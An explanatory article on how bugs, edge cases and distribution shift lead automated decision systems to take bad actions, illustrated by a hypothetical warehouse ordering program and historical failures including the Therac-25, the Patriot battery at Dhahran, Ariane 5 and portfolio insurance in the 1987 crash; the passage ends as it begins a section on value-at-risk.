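# Edge-Case Failure and Poor Forecasting in Automated Decision Systems

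## How an edge case, a bug or a bad forecast becomes an action

An automated decision system is a computer system that acts without a person approving each action. It may make a purchase, place a share order, set a crew roster or turn a steering wheel. Occasionally, such a system takes an action that any competent person in the same position would have refused to take. The cause is often an input nobody planned for, a mistake in the software, or a forecast based on conditions that no longer hold.

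The path from fault to action has the same five steps in nearly every system. The system receives an input, such as a sales record or a camera image. It uses the input to estimate or forecast something it cannot observe directly, such as next week's demand or where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. A decision rule turns the estimate into a choice, and the system carries out that choice. If the system cannot proceed, it falls back on a backup computer, a safe stop or a person. Where software only advises, somebody reads the number before anything happens. That reader also catches absurd numbers, but this duty is seldom in the job description, and nobody takes it over when the reader is removed.

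### A warehouse that orders its own stock

A hypothetical warehouse program reorders one bottled drink every week. Its input is the number of bottles customers request each day. It forecasts that next week's demand will be like last week's, and its decision rule is to order seven days of forecast demand. Customers request 100 bottles a day, so the program orders 700. If it crashes or cannot produce a number, the fallback is a human buyer who fills in the order.

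One Monday the supplier changes the quantity field on its order form from single units to cases of 12. The program still enters 700, meaning bottles. The supplier ships 700 cases, which is 8,400 bottles, or twelve weeks of stock. This is a bug because the software does not do what its makers intended.

In another week, a heatwave raises demand to 400 bottles a day. The program uses that figure as its forecast for the next week and orders 2,800 bottles. The heatwave then ends, demand returns to 100 a day, and the warehouse holds four weeks of stock. The code worked as written, but it applied a relationship (next week resembles last week) outside its regime, the conditions in which that relationship stays roughly the same.

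Later the company decides to stop selling the drink. Customers keep requesting 100 a day through the website, so the program orders 700 bottles that the company will never sell. The requests are real and accurately recorded, but this is an edge case because nobody had written a rule for products the company no longer sells.

None of these orders reaches the human buyer, because in each case the program produces a plausible whole number and doesn't crash. Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, a set of notes for a Stanford course, describes the same problem in machine learning generally. A wrong prediction is harder to notice than a timeout or a crash because it looks like any other prediction. The notes open with a real case similar to the invented one. A company bought a model to forecast its weekly need for each grocery item and was happy with it for a year.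 Then the forecasts drifted, and food expired when they were too high and sales were lost when they were too low. The inventory team corrected the forecasts by hand until they became too bad to use. This is an executive's anecdote about an unnamed firm, but people there still reviewed the forecasts before ordering and could stop using the model.

### Telling the faults apart

"Edge case" is the loosest of the terms. In older software usage, it meant an extreme value or a boundary condition (Koopman 2026, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*). *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues 2024) uses it for rare and unexpected situations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, objects that what people consider rare is irrelevant. For Koopman, anything the training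 data under-represent is an edge case, even if people meet it every day.

The warehouse example supports that objection, since shops drop products all the time and the situation was rare only in the material the programmers worked from. It also fits Koopman's observation that ordinary things can combine to make an edge case. For example, a person, a stop sign and a pole could be someone leaning on a fixed sign or a road worker holding one. A car should eventually drive past the person leaning on the sign, but it should wait for the road worker to turn the sign. But Koopman also holds that, equipment defects aside, every mistake a driverless car makes is by definition an edge case. That definition is so broad that it also covers the heatwave, so it doesn't help anyone choose a repair. It is more useful to define an edge case narrowly, as a valid but rare input or situation that nobody built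 or trained the system to handle.

Unit-switch bugs often start outside the team they affect. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, draws on experience at Google to describe how one group's model comes to depend on data that another group owns and may change at any time. Even an improvement to the data can harm the models that use it. The paper also criticizes such systems for passing around raw numbers without recording what they mean. For example, a field for cases will accept the number 700 even if it was a count of bottles.

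The faults can look alike from the outside. Suppose the switch to cases had affected the demand record instead of the order form. The program would have received 8.3 a day instead of 100 and ordered 58 bottles, and the chart would have looked like a collapse in demand. According to Huyen, a large share of the apparent changes in data on monitoring screens are internal errors. The head of technology at one monitoring company put the share at 80%, but that is a single vendor's guess. Huyen also cites firmer evidence from a review by two Google engineers, Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood. They found that 60 of 96 breakdowns in a large machine-learning pipeline had causes with no direct link to machine learning. Their count covers only breakdowns that somebody noticed, so it probably under-represents forecasts that were wrong without causing an obvious failure.

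### Distribution shift

Researchers call the gap between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use *distribution shift*. Write x for the input and y for the outcome the model predicts. In the training data, pairs of x and y follow some joint probability distribution, P_train(x, y). In use they follow another, P_deploy(x, y). Distribution shift means that

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y).

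A joint distribution splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x), and either factor can change. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is given that input.

Suppose the warehouse forecasts sales from the temperature. A hot summer brings more 30-degree days, but the warehouse sells as many bottles on each one as before. Only the inputs have changed, which researchers call covariate shift. If a rival shop opens across the road in a summer with the usual temperatures, and the warehouse then sells half as many bottles on a 30-degree day, the relation between input and outcome has changed. This is usually called concept shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes both shifts for traffic lights that respond to the number of vehicles in each lane. Traffic can grow beyond anything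 in the training data, or the same queue of cars can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes than it was in training. Lenders face both kinds too, and *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in loan policy as a common example of a changed relation.

More data will often fix errors caused by a change in inputs, but a change in how inputs relate to outcomes is harder to fix. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that no method can hold up against arbitrary changes of this kind, because the old data doesn't contain them. The new inputs don't reveal them either. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the relation shifted by 5% and the inputs kept their old pattern, retraining the confidence threshold on fresh outcomes brought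 precision (the share of given answers that were right) back to 0.913, but only by roughly halving the number of answers. At 10%, the recalibrated system stopped answering. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes. In the warehouse, a monitor on the thermometer would show nothing unusual after the rival opened, and the evidence, unsold bottles, would pile up only after the order had shipped.

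Real changes rarely involve only one factor. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts, in which the inputs and their relation to the outcome change together, as the most realistic category. The heatwave input, a week at 400 bottles a day, was also at a level absent from the program's records, so there was no old relation at that level to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves more generally that the standard measure of a changed relation is ill-defined once new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. Nobody had checked the program's forecasts at that level, but it ordered as usual. Learned models often give similarly confident answers to inputs unlike any in their training data.

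An edge case can occur without any shift in the data. For example, dropped products may always have been a small part of the business. But if the company drops half its range in one season, the edge case has become a shift.

### When a mistake becomes unacceptable

All forecasts are off by some amount. If the program orders 700 bottles and customers want 650, that is an ordinary error that a good buyer would also have made. An action is unacceptable when a competent person with the same information would have refused to take it. For example, no buyer who knew that the field now meant cases would have approved an order for 8,400 bottles.

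The heatwave order is harder to judge. A buyer who saw only the column of requests might well have ordered 2,800, but one who also knew that week's weather would not have. The judgement therefore depends on whose information counts. It makes sense to count whatever the organisation knew when it acted, even if nobody had connected that information to the program, but not facts that emerged afterwards. If only the program's inputs counted, a company could excuse almost any action by giving its system less information.

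Safety engineers more often work with averages. They define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and may ask whether a fleet of driverless cars does less harm than human drivers would. The case for this is strong, because a fleet that kills fewer people is an improvement even if some of its mistakes look absurd. A test built on human refusal could also penalise a machine just for failing in unfamiliar ways. Koopman (2024) lists what the average leaves out: negligent driving, losses that a company writes off as rare, and risk that falls unevenly. The San Francisco Fire Department recorded 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, a poor district. The average is useful for deciding whether to run the fleet at all, and the refusal test for deciding whether a particular action needs an explanation and a repair.

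The competent person in the definition is imaginary. After a serious failure, inquiries, regulators and courts make the judgment, and their standard can change. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *tolerable risk* (2013) as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. By that definition, a risk can become intolerable even if the machine doesn't change.

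### What a cap stops, and what it costs

An engineer can place a hard limit between the decision rule and the action to block anything beyond a set size, price or range. Stock exchanges and brokers use such limits on share orders. Sculley and colleagues recommend them for any learning system that acts in the world. They say the limits should be broad enough not to trigger without cause, and that hitting one should alert a person.

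Give the warehouse a cap of 1,400 bottles, twice the normal order.

| Situation | Program's order (bottles) | A good buyer's order | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 700 | 700 | Passes |
| Field switched to cases | 8,400 | 700 | Blocked |
| Heatwave that ends | 2,800 | 700 | Blocked |
| Product no longer on sale | 700 | 0 | Passes |
| Rival closes, demand stays at 400 a day | 2,800 | 2,800 | Blocked |

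The cap stops both of the large errors, but it stops the order for 8,400 bottles only if the check counts bottles. The program still wrote 700 in the order form, and a check that compared that number with 1,400 without converting it to bottles would have let the order through. The order for the dropped product passes because its size is not unusual.

The last row shows the drawback of a cap. When the rival closes for good and its customers arrive, the shop needs to order 2,800. That is the same size as the mistaken order, so any cap that reduces one also reduces the other. If the program trims the order to 1,400, the shelf is empty halfway through the week and the shop loses 1,400 sales.

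How strict to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the surge will last, s the cost of a surplus bottle and m the cost of a missed sale. Trimming the order from 2,800 to 1,400 saves 1,400 surplus bottles if the surge ends and loses 1,400 sales if it lasts. Letting the full order through is therefore the better bet when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × s, which is to say when

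p > s / (s + m).

If a surplus bottle costs as much as a missed sale, the order should go through whenever the surge is more likely than not to last. If it costs three times as much, as it might with fresh milk, the probability that the surge will last has to exceed three quarters. Setting a fixed cap means making this decision in advance for every future surge.

Sending blocked orders to the human buyer avoids some of the loss if the buyer is at the desk. Sculley and colleagues warn that relying on people to answer alerts is brittle when time is short, and that thresholds set by hand go out of date. After the rival closes, a cap of 1,400 would trigger an alert every week, and a buyer who approves the same alert every Monday may well approve one that should be rejected.

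### Exposure

A fault appears more often in a system that acts more often. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure, which is the number of actions. If a fault appears in one car trip per million, a person who makes two trips a day would take about 1,370 years to make a million trips. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week would average one failure every two weeks, or 26 a year. If the failures occur independently, the chance of at least one in any four weeks is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%.

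Fleets of that size exist. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet, said in remarks on the first quarter of 2026 that its driverless-taxi company Waymo had passed 500,000 fully autonomous rides a week (reproduced in 9to5Google, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone that September. At that rate, the same fault would appear in the state about every 20 days.

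Such faults are hard to find by testing beforehand. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trips without a failure. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies industrial safety, points out that nearly all randomly chosen tests can turn out to be safe cases, leaving too few failures to estimate the failure rate.

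Fixing each fault as it turns up may not help much either. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles and drive a billion miles in testing. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles. It meets every kind about ten times in testing, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles. Nearly all of the roughly 1,000 surprises it meets are different, so testing reveals only 1% of the kinds. After the engineers fix those, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million. The second car's world has a heavy tail, meaning that unusual events are far more common in total than a bell curve would predict. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide, and it would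 take evidence from the road to show which car is closer to reality.

The exposure sum gives an average, so it doesn't show how errors are spread over time. Edge cases tend to arrive one at a time, but a bug in shared code can cause errors everywhere at once. If the warehouse buys 300 products from the supplier that changed its form, all 300 orders go out twelve times too large on the same Monday.

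## Safety-critical software and inputs its designers had ruled out, 1985–1996

Programmers often leave a case out of their code because they reason that it cannot happen. Between 1985 and 1996, such reasoning proved wrong for a radiation machine, a missile battery and a rocket. Investigators traced the resulting failures to particular variables and calculations.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

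Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in Canada and the United States installed eleven of the machines. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, documented six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three patients died of complications from the overdoses, though one already had terminal cancer.

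The machine made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, which required a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. A turntable moved a target and a filter into the beam for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. The stronger beam could kill a patient if the wrong equipment was in front of it.

In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then corrected the letter and started the treatment. One part of the program had already read the "x" and begun setting the machine's bending magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits throughout that time, but it cleared the flag that enabled the check after setting the first magnet, so it did not detect her correction. Another part of the program did read the new letter and moved the turntable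 to the electron position. The beam then came on with X-ray settings and the turntable in the electron position. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time.

The patient's doctors had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The radiation saturated the dose sensor, which gave a low reading, so the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a "treatment pause", the category for minor problems. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had often done before, and the machine fired again. She had approved an electron treatment, and nothing on her screen showed that the machine was set up for anything else.

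AECL's engineers ran tests for a day and could not reproduce the fault. Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died the following month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could trigger the malfunction. They found that it depended on typing speed, and Hager needed some practice before he could edit fast enough to cause it.

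The overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. While the machine was setting up, the program added one to a counter on every pass through a routine, and it checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. But the counter occupied one byte, which can only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient. A man due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

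AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, also contained the bug behind the Tyler accidents, but its independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that the students were triggering the bug by editing their entries in unusual ways. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's hardware safeguards in the Therac-25, reasoning that software could do the checking. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion.

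Such numbers affected how people responded to the injuries. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns that December, the staff relied on this figure when they ruled out the machine as the cause.

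AECL eventually fixed both bugs. It also added a separate sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. Leveson and Turner considered the hardware more important than the bug fixes because "there is always another software bug". Engineers only partly learned this lesson. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still used hardware backups, software often controlled them.

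### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The designers of the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours at each site. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile approached. The battery did not engage the missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times article *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported 97 wounded.

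*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains the failure. After the radar first detected an object, the computer predicted where a Scud would be when the radar next looked, and processed signals only from a window around that point, called the range gate. If the object was in the window, the system treated it as a Scud and tracked it. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second.

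To convert the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply by 0.1. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The stored value was too small by about 0.0000000954, and the error grew with every tick:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated that this moved the window 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be nearer 575 metres. Both distances are far more than half the window's width, or about 137 metres, the shift at which the system lost its target. The window moved that far after some 20 hours.

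A slightly slow clock should matter little when the computer needs only the short interval between two radar readings, because nearly all of the error cancels. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the errors did not cancel because programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the code but not others. The computer was therefore subtracting a time with one error from a time with another.

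The Army learned of the drift on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, from Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but they did not use the data to calculate when the system would stop tracking. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant, because they assumed nobody ran a battery for that long. Rebooting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

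### Ariane 5 and its identical backup

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the fault to software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Both rockets used a guidance unit that measured the vehicle's movement and passed the results to the main computer. Part of its software aligned the sensors before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight to allow a quick restart if someone halted the countdown in its last seconds. That had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

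The alignment code converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error when converted. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value exceeded the 16-bit limit.

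The rocket carried a backup guidance unit with the same hardware and software as the active one. Both units measured the same motion, so both failed the same way, the backup about a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then shut itself down, as its specification required, and sent a diagnostic pattern that the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

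This is a common-cause failure, in which a main system and its backup fail for the same reason. Such failures make a backup much less useful. If two units each fail on one flight in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 100 million. If a tenth of each unit's failures come from a shared cause, both fail on about one flight in 100,000, a thousand times as often. A design error in identical software is the extreme case, because every failure is shared. Another common-cause failure occurred in UK air traffic control in 2023.

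The Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup is sensible. It also found that the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and that in 1992 they had decided to use simulated units instead of real ones in full-system tests. When investigators later ran the software with the actual trajectory, it failed as it had in flight. *Ariane 501* (1996), a European Space Agency notice, lists the remedies, which included switching off the alignment function after lift-off, keeping the processor running when it detects a fault, and testing the unit's electronics on real trajectories.

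### Why testing cannot rule out very rare failures

A test using Ariane 5's trajectory would have caught the Ariane fault, because the failure was certain on that trajectory. The Tyler fault occurred only when the operator made a particular correction at a particular speed. For failures that depend on rare combinations like this, a simple calculation shows the limits of testing.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, a tester who has seen a clean record can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest value that survives satisfies

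(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the figure of three million failure-free trips needed to show a rate below one in a million, and it also determines how many miles a driverless car must cover to be shown safe. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only accident rates above about 0.6%, or one patient in 167.

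Aircraft designers often require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine and 34,000 years on ten running in parallel. A single failure would end the failure-free run, and if engineers then changed the code, they would have to restart the test because the changed code is strictly a new program.

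Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this problem, including projecting a program's future reliability from how it improves as programmers remove bugs. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six recorded stages of repair. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They estimated that programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Their estimates for six programs, including this one, ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

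Faster testing saves much time only for programs that receive inputs infrequently. According to Butler and Finelli, a program that receives one input a day could meet the target in about 16 months if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Suppose a system has run for t hours without a failure, and that before the test every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives λ the probability density t × e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over that density gives

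P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s).

A thousand hours of testing without failure justifies only a 50% chance that the next thousand hours will also be free of failure, and the same holds for any two equal periods. Someone with good reason to trust the system beforehand can be more optimistic, but most of that confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

A program could meet the billion-hour target even if no one could demonstrate it by testing. Engineers also have other evidence, such as code reviews, mathematical proofs and years of service, and a proof can cover inputs that nobody would think to test. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and Ariane 5's guidance unit did what its specification required. Service history, like testing, covers only the conditions in which the system has run. Safety standards have not resolved the difficulty.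 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the majority output is used. The method is attractive because, if the versions failed independently, the chance of them failing together would be the product of their individual chances of failure. A team can show that one program fails less than once in 100,000 hours by running ten copies for about three and a half years. Two such programs, if their failures were independent, would both fail in the same hour less than once in ten billion hours.

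In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

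The students' programs could fail together more often than chance would predict even if no one copied. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that this happens whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, the pair fails together on 10% × 10% of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs.

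Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed N-version programming, objected that the experiment tested the method poorly. They said proper use required more thorough testing and strict rules for keeping teams apart and resolving ambiguities in the specification. They also argued that students' work on one small problem was weak evidence about professional teams. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. They added that the Los Angeles group's own experiments had used students.

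The critics were right that the effect could well be smaller in a disciplined project. But multiplying two failure rates assumes that the failures are fully independent. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can confirm this for very low failure rates, because observing enough joint failures would take the same impossible amount of testing. They also considered the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

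### Whether such accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage these systems, because complexity calls for operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control.

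Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to disprove this, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had far fewer accidents than their dangers suggested. The researchers credited constant training, people checking each other's work, and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Their work became known as the high-reliability school. Its evidence is open to the same objection as a clean test record, since a few decades without a catastrophe cannot rule out one that happens once a century on average. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had an apparently excellent safety record, and found enough near misses to side largely with Perrow.

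Leveson accepts much of Perrow's description but not his pessimism. She and Turner wrote that most accidents come from complex interactions, and that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake. But she holds that engineers can design safety into a whole system, and she distinguishes safety from the reliability of the parts. Ariane's guidance units were reliable in the narrow sense that they did what their specification required. A better backup policy could have kept the rocket under control despite the conversion error.

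The investigations give her side considerable support. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the Therac-25's turntable. AECL did not agree to one until February 1987, after four more overdoses. The Army had the Israeli data on the Patriot two weeks before the attack. In both cases somebody had identified the problem, and fixing it would have taken little effort.

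Perrow's defenders can reply that warnings are easy to recognize only in hindsight. One clinic's Therac-25 stopped for dose-rate malfunctions about 40 times on some days, and an operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to such messages. Leveson and Turner blame design and management for this, but Perrow also expected complex machines to produce this kind of confusion. His theory is hard to refute, because a long run without accidents is compatible with it.

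The Therac-20 is the best evidence that design can protect patients from software errors. Because its circuits did not depend on the software being correct, they protected patients from a bug that nobody had yet found. The US Food and Drug Administration took the same view when it reviewed the repaired Therac-25. Ed Miller, who directed its standards enforcement for such devices, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain that AECL had found every software problem, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

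## Market and supply-chain forecasts that failed when conditions changed, 1987–2008

Prices and orders respond to what people do, so a trading or ordering rule that works for one firm can fail when many firms follow it. This happened to pension funds in 1987, and later to network equipment makers and hedge funds.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so the owner loses nothing more if the market falls below that price. In the 1980s Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at the University of California, Berkeley, sold large investors a way to get similar protection without buying an option. The investor held a mix of shares and cash, selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose.

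Option-pricing theory gives the right mix. Let S be the share price, K the floor, T the time left in years and σ the annual volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns). Ignoring interest and dividends, a fund that wants to imitate one share plus a put option should hold N(d) shares and keep the rest in cash, where N(d) is the area under the bell curve to the left of d, and

d = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T).

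With a floor of $100, a year to run and a volatility of 20%, the fund should hold 0.54 of a share when the price is $100 and 0.33 when it is $90, so it sells about a fifth of a share as the price falls. Most programs sold stock index futures instead of shares. These are contracts whose value follows a whole index, and they were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares.

The rule works only if trading is cheap and prices move in small steps, as Rubinstein (1988) acknowledged after the crash in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*. In the example, the fund starts with $107.97, the price of the share plus the value of the option. If the share drops to $77.40 before the fund can trade, the fund loses $12.20 and has $95.77, below its floor. The rule also needs somebody to buy the futures at every step, and nobody had promised to do that, whereas the seller of a real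 put option has promised to pay.

Nicholas Brady's Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year. From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October, bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers helped push the market down by about 10%. A typical program would sell more than 20% of a portfolio after such a fall, so portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion of shares by the weekend, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

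Other traders could work out that these sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply. On Monday 19 October, there were so many more sell orders than buy orders that many New York dealers did not open trading in their shares for up to an hour. One institution sold 13 baskets of shares, each worth nearly $100 million, before it stopped at about 2 p.m. Traders called arbitrageurs normally kept share and futures prices close by buying futures when they were cheap and selling the matching shares. In the afternoon, delays in the stock exchange's order system led some of them to withdraw, and the futures fell 20 points below the share index. That gap frightened off potential share buyers.

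On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6%, and the main index future fell 29%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of actual shares. These sales were still a fraction of the $20 billion to $30 billion that the Presidential Task Force estimated their formulas required over the whole episode. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each investor had assumed it could sell quickly at close to the current price, which was true only if the others did not try at the same time.

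The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the futures traded, appointed its own committee, including Merton Miller, a finance professor at Chicago, and Myron Scholes, co-inventor of the option formula. Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988), in *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, accepted that the insurers had sold heavily but calculated that other investors' selling on the New York exchange was three to five times as great. The exchange's staff also compared price changes over 15-minute intervals with trading by pension funds and brokers, and found no reliable relation. Prices had fallen as far in many countries with no portfolio insurance. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets lost more than 20% that month, and that the US fall was the fifth smallest in local currency.

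An interested party had chosen the committee, but the foreign evidence is strong and shows that markets could crash without portfolio insurance. It is less useful for judging how much the insurers worsened the American fall, because New York had its largest one-day points drop to that point on the Friday, before the severe declines began in Asia. The 15-minute test would also miss anyone who sold because they expected the insurers to sell later. Miller's committee conceded that this fear may have mattered more than the actual sales, and recommended quicker publication of pending insurance trades. Six months after the crash, Leland and Rubinstein themselves wrote in *Comments on the Market Crash* that a general panic and selling by a few large traders were both plausible causes. They wrote that either one meant rejecting the standard model of how markets set prices.

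The Presidential Task Force recommended trading halts, and US exchanges adopted them in 1988. The task force's evidence came from Tuesday 20 October 1987, when the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m. Shares rose 125 points in 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. Miller and colleagues credited the day's recovery to companies announcing share buybacks and to the Federal Reserve's promise to support the banks. The halts had no effect in the flash crash of May 2010, because prices did not fall far enough to trigger them.

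### Value-at-risk and the bell curve

In the 1990s banks began to summarise their trading risk in one number, value-at-risk. A one-day 99% value-at-risk of $2 million means the bank expects to lose more than $2 million on only one trading day in a hundred. J.P. Morgan published its method in 1994. Two years later the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses.

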